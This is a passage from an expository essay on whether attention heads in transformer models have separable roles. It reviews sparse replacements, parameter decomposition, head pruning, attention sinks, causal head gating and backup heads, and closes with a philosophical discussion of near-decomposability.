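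Jermyn and colleagues, whose work He and colleagues cite, built a case in which five known units share two heads. This proves that the arrangement is possible but not how often training produces it, because the researchers specified the five units themselves.

He and colleagues developed Lorsa (Low-Rank Sparse Attention), which replaces a whole attention layer in a trained model and learns to reproduce the layer's output from the same input. In the language model Pythia-160M, a normal layer has 12 heads. Its replacement has about 6,000 much narrower heads. Each can write in only one direction, and only the 64 most active contribute at any token. If the original heads mix several units, the narrow heads should separate them.

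About 25% of the learned units extend over several original heads. One of them continues repeated sequences specifically for the word "you", and it is split almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. Both are induction heads, so the label "induction head" would be correct for either, but it is less specific than the unit's role and omits that this role is split between two heads.

The 25% figure supports the view less than it may seem. About three quarters of the units are not spread out in this way, and He and colleagues note that some units, such as induction, sit mostly in one head. The figure also describes units in the replacement, Lorsa, which could reach the right output in a different way from the original heads. Lorsa has eight times as many parameters per layer as the original in Pythia-160M and is trained only to produce the right output.

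Its units do not always have self-sufficient roles either. In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues found that three units carry the first number of "36+62=" to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, a second to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Each unit has an accurate short label, but 36 appears in none of the labels, so one has to combine all three to identify the number.

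### Dividing the weights instead of the heads

A method that divides a model's own weights avoids the worry that a replacement works differently from the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues introduced one, called adversarial parameter decomposition, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), a paper from the interpretability research company Goodfire.

Its starting point is that a network probably uses only some of its weights on any one input. If the same weights are needed together again and again, they may form one mechanism, wherever they lie in the architecture. The method therefore writes each weight matrix as a sum of parameter subcomponents,

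$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. Singular value decomposition has the same form, but it requires the directions to be at right angles and allows no more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. There can be more subcomponents than that, and they are chosen by their effect on the network's output.

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements:

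1. The subcomponents add up to the original weights.
2. As few of them as possible matter on any one input.
3. The output stays the same when one removes any combination of those that do not matter.
4. Each subcomponent is as simple as possible.

For the first requirement, the method tracks whatever the subcomponents fail to cover and trains this remainder to be small. For the second, it trains another network to give each subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. A value of 1 means the subcomponent must be kept, and a value of 0 means removing all or part of it should not affect the output. Training pushes these values down.

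The third requirement is the strictest. The method replaces each weight matrix with

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

and also scales the remainder by some factor between 0 and 1. Training penalises any difference between the new output and the original one. The method draws some of the factors $m_c$ at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible, which is the "adversarial" part.

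Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together is not enough, because their effects can cancel. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to some quantity and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test that only removes them together could make both seem unimportant. Removing only one changes the result, so both matter under the stricter test.

Without the stricter test, the method could pass by building a lookup table with one subcomponent for each training example. Each subcomponent would give the right output for its own example and be marked as unimportant for all others. The output would be perfect, but the subcomponents would have nothing to do with how the network works. Restoring some of the "unimportant" subcomponents at random would reveal this by ruining the output.

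The fourth requirement is partly built in, since each subcomponent has only one reading direction and one writing direction. But Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that a subcomponent could have two unrelated roles, one when the input pointed along its reading direction and another when it pointed the opposite way. They therefore added a penalty on subcomponents that matter very often, which favors splitting them.

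### A small language model in about 10,000 pieces

They decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and six attention heads per layer, which they had trained on part of *The Pile*. The method had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices and used 9,972 of them. On average, 205 of these matter at any one token.

The decomposition captures much of the model, but far from everything. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71 on new text. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents with an importance above zero at each token, the loss rose to 2.94, a level the original had reached about 12% of the way through training. The third requirement is also only partly met. A 20-step search for the most damaging removal found one that moved the output moderately far from the original, with a KL divergence (a measure of the difference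 between two sets of probabilities) of 0.83. With 320 steps, the divergence reached 40.2, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents severely damages the model's output.

### Attention to the previous token

For attention heads, the important feature of this method is that it treats the query weights of a whole layer as one matrix. A subcomponent can therefore act in one head, in several, or in all six. The attention score in head $h$ becomes a sum over pairs of one query subcomponent $c$ and one key subcomponent $c'$:

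$$\text{score}^h_{t,t'} = \sum_{c,c'} (x_t \cdot V_{Q,c})\,\bigl(U_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}^{h}\bigr)\,(V_{K,c'} \cdot x_{t'})$$

The outer factors measure how strongly the current token $t$ and the earlier token $t'$ match the two reading directions. Only the middle factor depends on the head. It also depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens, through a rotation $R_\tau$ that encodes position.

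Many language models have a previous-token head, which gives most of its attention to the token before the current one. In this model, that head is L1.H1 (layer 1, head 1, counting from 0), which gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in the layer also attend to that token a good deal, so one might label L1.H1 "previous token" and treat the others as weaker copies.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a query subcomponent, q:316, and a key subcomponent, k:329, which matter at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. In several heads, their joint contribution to the attention score is largest for tokens a short distance back and weak or negative for tokens further away. When the researchers removed q:316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended there strongly. Removing other query subcomponents had no distinguishable effect on average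 attention. Subtracting only the joint contribution of q:316 and k:329 from the scores also destroyed attention to recent tokens.

This is good evidence against assigning the behaviour to L1.H1 alone. It is less clear whether the heads share one mechanism. The six heads compute their attention weights in parallel from the same input, so the part of q:316 in one head cannot affect the attention weights of another head in that layer. They could have six separate mechanisms that read the same direction. Removing q:316 removes its part in all six heads at once, so attention would fall across heads whether they share one mechanism or have six.

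The training objective also favours sharing a subcomponent across heads, because the method minimises the number of subcomponents that matter. One subcomponent that acts in six heads counts once, whereas a separate subcomponent for each head would count six times. If several heads read the same direction, the objective therefore favours merging their weights, even if the heads use the result differently.

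Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads read from when they move information and found about as much overlap as expected by chance, or slightly less. The heads therefore probably attend to the same recent tokens but pick up different information from them. For explaining where the layer attends, q:316 is a better unit than any head, but the differences between heads still matter for explaining what information moves.

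The query subcomponent q:316 contributes to at least two behaviours, depending on which key subcomponent it works with. It also works with k:119, which matters on punctuation, line breaks and some common words such as "the" and "and". Together they direct attention to earlier syntax boundaries, such as the end of a sentence. The distance varies between heads, from very recent boundaries in L1.H2 to ones many tokens back in L1.H4.

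### A subcomponent that lies mostly in two heads

Another query subcomponent in the same layer, q:308, better fits the idea of a head with its own role. It responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". Most of its weight is in L1.H3, with a smaller share in L1.H5 and a negligible amount elsewhere. Someone who studied L1.H3 by itself could find most of what q:308 does.

However, q:308 does not matter for every linking verb. In "the challenge is enormous", it responds strongly to "is" but has no causal importance. It usually matters when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb, as in "there is a risk". This is because the score multiplies the query factor by the key factor. One suitable key subcomponent, k:218, responds to "it". Another, k:485, responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If the earlier text contains none of these words, the key factors are small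 and q:308 has little influence on attention, however strongly it responds to the verb.

A label based only on what activates q:308 would therefore be "linking verbs", which correctly describes the activation but is wrong about when the model uses the subcomponent. A better description would be that q:308 and k:218 together detect "it" followed by a linking verb. This is still slightly inaccurate, because the pair often connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

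Besides this behaviour, L1.H3 seems to attend to certain syntax boundaries, and it appears to be at least weakly involved in attention to the previous token. Both parts of the view therefore have some support in this layer, since single heads take part in several behaviours and the same behaviours are spread over several heads.

### Are the new units easier to label?

Bushnaq and colleagues used a test called intruder detection to measure how coherent the subcomponents are. A language model receives several texts on which a subcomponent matters and one on which it doesn't, and has to pick out the odd one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The task should be much easier if the texts on which the subcomponent matters share a clear theme.

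The researchers compared the results with those for transcoders, which are wider, sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLP layers. The subcomponents did about as well as transcoder units trained to imitate one layer at a time, and better than units trained on the model's final output. To get these results, the researchers had to ignore cases in which a subcomponent's importance was below 0.1. Without this cutoff, the scores were much lower. They defend the cutoff by saying that the model performed about equally well without those cases.

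The comparison didn't include whole attention heads or neurons, so it can't show that subcomponents are easier to label than the units they are meant to replace. A coherent set of texts also doesn't guarantee a correct label. For example, the automated labels missed that q:149 and q:497 tend to be active just after the first token of a text. Some subcomponents still look polysemantic, such as one in the first MLP layer that responds to female names and text about women but also to other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

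The number of subcomponents in use gives a different kind of support. Many methods that learn a set of units use more of them when more are allowed, because a broad unit splits into several narrow ones. This makes it hard to tell which version, if any, corresponds to something in the network. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. (The figure of 9,972 uses a looser criterion based on average importance.) With transcoders, by contrast, the number of active units grew roughly in line with the number available.

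This makes it less likely that the researchers' choice of size determines how finely the method divides the network. But equal counts do not show that the runs found the same subcomponents. The count could also be stable because the training penalties favour a certain level of detail, and the network's roles might not lie at that level.

### Testing the case against the head

The simplest argument that roles extend over several heads is that the subcomponents do. Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 have some weight in every head, and none lies entirely in one. Bushnaq and colleagues rightly call this only weak evidence. A vector of random numbers would also have about a sixth of its squared length in each of six heads. A subcomponent may have weight in a head without affecting what that head does, because the matching key is missing or softmax leaves the attention weights almost unchanged.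 The case of q:316 is stronger because the researchers also removed that subcomponent and observed the result.

The model's small size is another limit. With only six heads per layer, it may have to share each head among more behaviours than a larger model would. It may also have fewer distinct behaviours to distribute. Lorsa's results suggest that larger models share heads too, but Lorsa uses a different method and defines a unit differently.

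A more basic problem is that the new units also depend on one another. Bushnaq and colleagues studied how the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", with a probability of 0.586. They removed everything that did not seem necessary and found six subcomponents that were enough for the prediction. Four carry information about gender from "princess" to the next token, and two respond to the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. The account is simple, and with only these six subcomponents the probability rises to 0.895.

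But these six are enough only if the other subcomponents stay switched off. When the researchers restored the most damaging combination of the others, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A set of 150 subcomponents withstood this test much better, though the probability still fell to 0.443. The larger set includes parts that hold back competing predictions, which a search only for parts that promote "her" would miss. The number of subcomponents in an explanation therefore depends heavily on whether it has to cover these background effects.

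Combinations still need to be studied when the units are smaller, but they can be easier to describe. "A linking verb looks for an earlier *it*" describes a specific interaction between two subcomponents. A list of everything that L1.H3 attends to would mix this interaction with the head's other behaviours. This is probably the best argument for the view, and it doesn't require every subcomponent to have a role.

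The evidence is more limited for CLIP's unclear heads. Bushnaq and colleagues studied only language models and mention vision models as a next step. If L21.H4 does several jobs, each of its 64 output directions should get a coherent label, and the labels should fall into a few distinct themes. If it shares a job with other heads, adding its output to theirs should produce a clearer list of labels than its own, which includes dogs, a bridge and castle walls. The second test is harder because the 64 heads that TextSpan labelled form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 groups of three, and some of these would produce a tidy list by chance. A result would be convincing only if researchers had a reason to choose the group before looking at its labels.

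## The view that a component has no role apart from the whole network

Researchers who divide heads into parts or join them into groups still assume that some unit in the network has its own role. A more sceptical view is based on another explanation that Gandelsman and colleagues gave for unclear heads, which is that some correspond to no coherent property.

The view has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that some heads do almost nothing, so a label for one of them describes the small variation left in its output. If that is true, we can discard these heads and keep labelling the rest. The strong version is that what a head does depends on which other heads are present, so no label for a single head could be right in general, even when the head's role seems clear.

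### Pruning heads from translation models

Evidence for the weak claim goes back to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019). Michel, Levy and Neubig studied an English-to-French translation model that scored 36.05 BLEU, a measure of how closely translations match human ones. They replaced the output of one head at a time with zeros. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence, changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed. For 4 of those 8, the score improved.

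Many heads can be removed one at a time but not all at once, so this result doesn't show that the other 88 heads were useless. When Michel and colleagues removed increasing numbers of heads from across the whole model, starting with the least important, performance held up until about 20% were gone and then dropped sharply. For a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence implies another, the limit was about 40%.

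The unimportant heads also seem to be a product of training. In a smaller translation model, performance early in training fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass through the training data, the researchers could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85% to 90% of the original score.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of the heads from an English-Russian model. They multiplied the output of each encoder head by a gate and trained the model to close as many gates as possible while still translating well. Closing 38 of 48 gates lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15. For film subtitles, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. The heads with recognisable roles, such as attending to a neighbouring word, were the last to be removed.

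However, Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could learn the functions of the removed ones. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words did begin to track syntax as well. The result shows how few heads the task needs, which may be far fewer than the original model used.

*The heads hypothesis* (Pande, Budhraja and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT's attention heads for four roles and found that, on average across four tasks, only 9.4% of heads had none of them. It defined each role by the tokens that a head should attend to: nearby tokens, syntactically related tokens, tokens in the same sentence, or the special markers that begin a text or separate its sentences. A head had a role if its average attention to those tokens was significantly more than three times its average attention to all tokens, across 1,000 inputs.

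That figure probably understates the number of idle heads, because 73.4% of heads counted as attending to the special markers. Pande and colleagues mention the hypothesis that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", an operation that changes nothing. If so, a head can count as having a role because it attends to the separator, which is where an idle head would attend.

### Attention sinks and inactive heads

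A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant. In language models this is often the first token, which receives a large share of attention despite having little meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Its value vector, which is what the head would pass on from it, is often close to zero, so a head that attends almost entirely to the sink adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

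Attention weights alone are a poor guide to whether a head is idle. One head may put 95% of its attention on a sink with a value vector of length 0.1 and 5% on a token with a value vector of length 10. The sink then contributes a vector of length 0.095 and the other token one of length 0.5, so the head still passes on information. Another head may spread its attention over many words whose value vectors all have length 0.1. Its output can't be longer than 0.1, even though its attention pattern makes it look active.

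In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 measures of inactivity in attention heads on 14 language models. The measures used attention weights, value vectors or the head's output. For each input, they set the output of every head that a measure classed as inactive to zero. They then checked how many heads they could switch off while keeping accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, within 1% of the original.

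Using attention to the first token, they could switch off 4.6% of heads on average. With the best of the other measures for each model, the figure was 12.2%, ranging from 5.8% to 20.6%. Choosing the best of eleven measures on the same test flatters the second figure somewhat, but one measure came first for 8 of the 14 models. It divides the average length of a head's output by the average for all heads in its layer:

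$$\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \lVert \text{head}^h_i \rVert}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \lVert \text{head}^{h'}_i \rVert}$$

Here $\text{head}^h_i$ is the output of head $h$ at token $i$, $N$ is the number of tokens, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the heads anew for each input, so the 12% may differ from one input to the next. They cite earlier work by Guo and colleagues, who found that the effect of removing a head from Llama-2-7B can depend on whether the text comes from Wikipedia or from the code-sharing site GitHub. A head that is idle on one kind of text may have a specific role on another, so the choice of probe data matters here, as it does for the neurons in BERT.

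### What removing idle heads costs

To call a head idle in general, one would have to remove it permanently and test the model on many tasks. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) did this for recent language models in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*. They ranked heads by their average attention to the marker that begins a text. In the three models they tested this way, removing any one of the highest-ranked heads hardly changed accuracy on MMLU. They then removed the top 12.5% of heads together.

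| Test | Gemma-3-4B, intact | Gemma-3-4B, pruned | Qwen3-4B, intact | Qwen3-4B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight multiple-choice tests (average) | 0.648 | 0.641 | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 0.605 | 0.588 | 0.442 | 0.376 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.750 | 0.543 |
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 0.392 | 0.263 | 0.861 | 0.317 |

The sink heads appear to contribute little on multiple-choice tests, but Qwen3-4B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy on word problems without them. Sok and colleagues call these heads "dumping grounds" for surplus attention, which fits the multiple-choice results much better than the word-problem results. The effect varies a good deal between models, as the larger Gemma-3-12B kept 93% of its accuracy on the same word problems.

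The drop doesn't prove that the removed heads do mathematics. A written solution takes many steps, and small disturbances at each step can add up to a wrong answer. Sok and colleagues also set the outputs to zero without correcting for this. They believe sink heads add nearly the same vector on every input, and later layers may have learned to depend on that vector. Mean-ablation would keep it, and so give a better estimate of how much information these heads carry.

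A head that contributes no information of its own might still help the network as a whole. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) reports Barbero and colleagues' argument that attention sinks keep the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar. Attention mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing in a deep network would blur their differences, so it helps if many heads do little. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites both work that treats the sink as a no-op and a recent argument that it encodes global information that affects the model's output.

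A gate can let an attention head be idle without a sink, a token where the head can harmlessly put its attention. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues, who gave each head a gate that can shrink its output depending on the input. Attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the model performed better on texts longer than those it had trained on.

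A model may also have more heads than it needs. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified attention layer with $H$ heads and data that contain $F$ hidden features. About $H - F$ heads could be removed without significant loss, leaving roughly one head per feature. This held for softmax variants that let a head give little weight to every token. With ordinary softmax, heads that didn't attend to the relevant token had to attend to irrelevant ones, which made their attention noisy.

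Nearly idle heads could explain some of CLIP's mixed lists, because TextSpan returns five descriptions even for a head whose output barely varies. If L21.H4 were nearly idle, its descriptions of dogs, a bridge and castle walls might reflect little more than noise. This would be easy to check by comparing the variance of its output with that of the other heads in its layer, which would also show how seriously to take the clear labels. But the published lists don't include these variances, and idle heads could account for most of CLIP's unclear heads only if they were much more common there than in language models.

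### One gate for every head

Testing the strong claim requires a different experiment, one that varies many heads together. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) did this with language models by multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the head unchanged and 0 removes it. Unlike Voita and colleagues, they kept the model's own weights fixed, so other heads could not learn to compensate for those removed. They adjusted all the gates together to make the model better at predicting the correct text for a given task.

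A single fit of this kind leaves an ambiguity. A gate may end up near 1 because the task needs the head, or because the head makes no difference and nothing pushed its gate down. Nam and colleagues therefore first fitted the gates without any extra pressure and then continued from that point twice, minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

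where $G_{l,h}$ is the gate of head $h$ in layer $l$, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the correct text. The first term is small when the model gives the correct text a high probability. In the second term, $\sigma^{-1}$ is a function that rises with the gate, clipped so that the first term stays dominant. A positive $\lambda$ pushes every gate gently towards 1, which gives the gates $G^+$, and a negative one pushes them towards 0, which gives $G^-$. Only heads that matter for the task should resist the push.

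| Class of head | $G^+$ (push towards 1) | $G^-$ (push towards 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+ \times (1 - G^-)$ |

The researchers checked these classes by starting from the gates $G^+$ and switching individual heads on and off. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less probable, removing interfering heads made it more probable, and removing irrelevant heads changed little.

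### Ten fits and ten different answers

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using three sets of tasks and repeating every fit with 10 random seeds. A head belongs to a class in a fit if its score for that class is at least 0.5. In the table below, the last two columns give the range over the four models.

| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in all 10 fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
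|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

For syntax, about a quarter of the heads are facilitating in a typical fit, but hardly any are in every fit. Across all tasks, 84.0% of heads are facilitating or interfering at least once. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for a task. They think individual heads may have no context-independent roles and may instead belong to a "flexible ensemble", in which each head's function depends on the configuration of the others.

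A head in the "irrelevant" class may have a large output that the task can do without as long as other heads remain, whereas an inactive head has a small output. This is why 63% of heads can be irrelevant to syntax when only about 12% are inactive on an average MMLU question.

The fits also agree more than chance would predict. Across the ten fits for syntax, around 70% of heads were facilitating at least once and around 1% every time. If each fit had picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% would have been facilitating at least once and about one in a million every time. Some heads are therefore much more likely than others to end up in a sufficient set. The agreement is stronger for mathematics, where up to 38.3% of heads were facilitating in every fit, compared with less than 0.2% for random picks. This agreement is hard to explain if heads have no stable roles.

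### Two heads that each look useless

Redundancy would also make the fits disagree, even if every head had a fixed role. For example, a network might give the right answer when the score for the right word is above 3. In one version, heads A and B each always add 4 to this score. In another, A adds 4 and B is a backup that adds 4 only when A's contribution is missing.

| | Score with two duplicates | Score with a backup | Answer |
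|---|---|---|---|
| Both heads present | 8 | 4 | right |
| A removed | 4 | 4 | right |
| B removed | 4 | 4 | right |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | wrong |

If the heads are removed one at a time, neither will appear to matter, whichever version the network follows. Yet the network can't answer if both are removed, and in the version with duplicates each head has an obvious role. The 2019 translation results could arise in this way, since most of the heads could be removed individually but not together.

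If causal head gating were applied to the two duplicates, a push towards 1 would leave both gates open. A push towards 0 could close one gate, but the other would then have to stay open. The head whose gate stays open counts as facilitating and the other as irrelevant. If chance decides which gate closes, each head is almost certain to be facilitating in at least one of ten fits, but has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of being facilitating in all ten. This is roughly the pattern for syntax, and here two heads with identical and unchanging roles produce it.

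B is harder to label when it is a backup for A. In the intact network, B adds nothing to the score, so a method like TextSpan would label it by whatever else it writes. Its role as a backup is visible only when A is missing.

### Backup heads and self-repair in real models

Backup heads exist in real networks. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 small, the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one fell by only about 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, started copying the name.

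*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair of this kind by comparing a head's direct effect with the effect of removing it. For example, if a head directly contributes 2 to the correct token's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, later components have made up for the other 1.5. The study replaced the output of each head in Pythia-1B with its output on other text, using a million tokens from *The Pile*. It found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but the repair was imperfect, so removing these heads still made a small but noticeable difference.

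*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found the same at the level of layers, where removing one attention layer led another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for backups. The study also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the token that currently scores highest. If a head that supports this token is removed, these layers presumably lower its score by less, so the score can recover without another head taking over the role. Self-repair alone is therefore weak evidence that another head has the same role.

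Gandelsman and colleagues saw signs of self-repair in CLIP too, so one might expect it among CLIP's attention heads. But nobody seems to have looked for backups of the unclear heads.

Redundancy may increase with model size. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They found heads that attend from the ambiguous word to the word that determines its meaning, in models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Some of these heads in the larger model did so even when the researchers inserted words between the two or changed the part of speech, so by that standard their role was clearer than that of the heads in the smaller model. But overwriting the weights that control their attention had only about a thirtieth of the effect it had in the smaller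 model, and no detectable effect on the final layer.

Rivière and Trott suggest that overlap between heads explains this, since the larger model has 16 times as many heads. Alternatively, the larger model may make little use of this attention, however consistent it is. Rivière and Trott also noticed that some heads lost influence during training while others came to carry the same information, so a role can pass from one head to another. They call this "passing the baton".

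### When a helpful head starts to interfere

Redundancy explains why a head can be facilitating in one fit and irrelevant in another, but it less easily explains why a head would help in one fit and do harm in another. The results of Nam and colleagues imply that this is common. For syntax in the smallest model, 72.1% of heads were facilitating in at least one fit and 57.2% were interfering in at least one. These add up to 129.3%, so at least 29% of heads were in both classes. For the other three models, the minimum is between 19% and 29%. A head could in principle fall into both classes in the same fit, but only if $G^+$ were lower than $G^-$, and the researchers say that the two rarely diverge.

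Some of these changes may be noise, because one unusual fit out of ten is enough to put a head in a class. For mathematics, the overlap has to be at least 7% in one model and 22% in another, while the figures for the other two are consistent with no overlap. Still, this is the best evidence for the strong claim, because it suggests that a head's contribution can change sign depending on which other heads are present.

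A component with a fixed role could still switch from facilitating to interfering. Suppose that head A wrongly adds 5 to a word's score and head B always subtracts 5 from the same score. With A present, B helps by cancelling the error. Without A, B does harm whenever that word is correct. The description "lowers the score of this word" fits B in both cases.

The strong claim therefore confuses what a head computes with how useful that computation is for the task. A head's weights determine its output for any input, and removing other heads does not change those weights. Other heads matter only because earlier ones change the head's input and later components change what happens to its output. Causal head gating classifies a head by how useful its contribution is to the task, so the head's class can change while its computation stays the same. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method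 identifies which heads matter but not what those heads compute.

This reply is limited because a rule that covers every possible input, though it always exists, may be far too complicated for a label. We usually describe a head by what it does on the inputs it receives in the intact network, and removing earlier heads can give it inputs well outside that range. For the backup head in the example, an adequate description would be "adds the name if no earlier head has done so". This is a simple role, but it refers to another head. The strong claim is right about such heads in that we can't state their role without mentioning the rest of the network.

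### Is a network nearly decomposable?

Philosophers of science have discussed the general form of this problem for decades. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building with thin partitions inside its rooms and thicker walls between them. The air within a room soon reaches an even temperature, while heat passes slowly between rooms. To predict what happens in one room over the next few minutes, we can ignore the other rooms. Over a longer period they matter, but only through their average temperatures.

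William Bechtel and Robert Richardson built on this idea in *Discovering Complexity* (1993), a book about how biologists and psychologists look for mechanisms. Researchers often begin by dividing what a system does into simpler operations (decomposition) and then assign each operation to a part (localisation). In both steps, they assume that the system is at least nearly decomposable. If the organisation of the whole largely determines what each part does, assigning one operation to each part will misrepresent how the system works.

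Applied to attention heads, the argument is as follows:

1. Labelling heads one at a time gives a correct explanation only if the network is nearly decomposable into heads.
2. What a head contributes depends heavily on which other heads are present, as self-repair and causal head gating show.
3. So the network is not nearly decomposable into heads, and labels for single heads can't explain it.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, shows how localisation can go wrong. They simulated the MOS 6502, the chip of an early home computer, which has about 3,500 transistors. They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games. Removal stopped all three games for nearly half of the transistors, none for about as many, and only some for a few hundred. It would be wrong to conclude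 that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors belong to circuits for simple operations such as addition, which the games happen to use differently.

The study shows that removing parts one at a time can mislead, but it is weak evidence that the parts have no roles. Engineers designed the chip from registers, adders and other units with definite functions, and each transistor works as a switch. The experiment did not reveal these functions because it described small parts in terms of large tasks. Similarly, a head that facilitates syntax in one fit but not in the next may have a stable role that the word "syntax" describes badly.

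Separability is also a matter of degree under Simon's definition, although the second premise makes it sound like a yes-or-no question. Language models are fairly separable by some measures. *The Hydra Effect* reports that layers are "relatively loosely coupled", because removing one usually affects only a few later layers. A head also receives only the sum of earlier heads' outputs, so it can't respond to each one separately, much as rooms affect one another through their average temperatures. But that sum is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it leaves far more scope for specific interactions than a temperature does.

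### Separate sets of heads for separate tasks

Two later experiments by Nam and colleagues support this more moderate view. The first compares causal head gating with causal mediation analysis, which tests a specific hypothesis about a head. For example, a prompt may give ten words with their opposites and then ask for the opposite of another word. The researchers shuffle the answers so the pairs no longer match, restore one head's output from the original prompt, and measure how far the model recovers. A head that restores the right answer presumably carries information about what the task is.

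In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, heads that stood out in this test were significantly more facilitating than the rest, measured by each head's highest score over several fits. The same was true of heads involved in an abstract pattern task, where some heads represent the pattern and others retrieve the word that completes it. So heads that researchers had assigned specific roles using another method were also more likely to belong to a sufficient set.

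In the second experiment, the researchers fitted one set of gates to make the model fail at five tasks when it had to infer them from examples but still succeed when it received an instruction. They then tested the gates on a sixth task that they had not used for fitting. They repeated this with each of the six tasks held out in turn, and also with the aims reversed, so that the model should fail with an instruction but succeed with examples.

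The gates carried over to new tasks. For turning singular nouns into plurals, gates fitted to remove instruction following reduced accuracy from 98% to 0% when the prompt gave instructions, but only from 98% to 92% when it gave examples. Gates fitted to remove learning from examples worked less well, because they reduced accuracy with examples to 0% but also reduced accuracy with instructions to 21%. Across the six tasks, performance in the format that the researchers wanted to keep stayed robust on three tasks with instructions and four with examples.

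The two abilities therefore depend on partly separate sets of heads, even though the role of any one head in these sets may be unclear. This would be surprising if every head's function depended on the whole network. It fits better with a network that is nearly decomposable into groups of heads, or into units that cut across heads, such as those parameter decomposition is meant to find. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) agrees with Nam and colleagues that the effects of heads are context-dependent, yet its theory predicts specialised heads, because dividing a layer's capacity among several heads reduces interference between the relations the layer has to represent. The theory also predicts that some heads can be pruned safely, so a network can be expected to contain both specialised and dispensable heads.

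Researchers could learn more from repeated fits. If a head tends to be open exactly when one other head is closed, the two are probably substitutes, and they can still have roles even though the fits disagree. If a head's class depends on many others with no such pattern, the strong claim becomes more plausible for that head. For CLIP, one could fit the gates to tasks such as recognising animals or places. L21.H4 might be irrelevant to every task in every fit, which would suggest that it is idle. It might instead be needed only when some particular head is missing, and then one could not learn its role from its mixed list, even by adding more candidate descriptions.

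## Does a label describe the component or the labelling method?

The mixed list for L21.H4 supports one view over another only if it depends on the head. If the same method would produce a similar list for a different head, or score a wrong label equally well, the list mainly reflects the method. Researchers can check this by giving the component a wrong label and scoring it again, or by running the same method on a random network instead of the trained one.

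### One neuron and a label that is too broad

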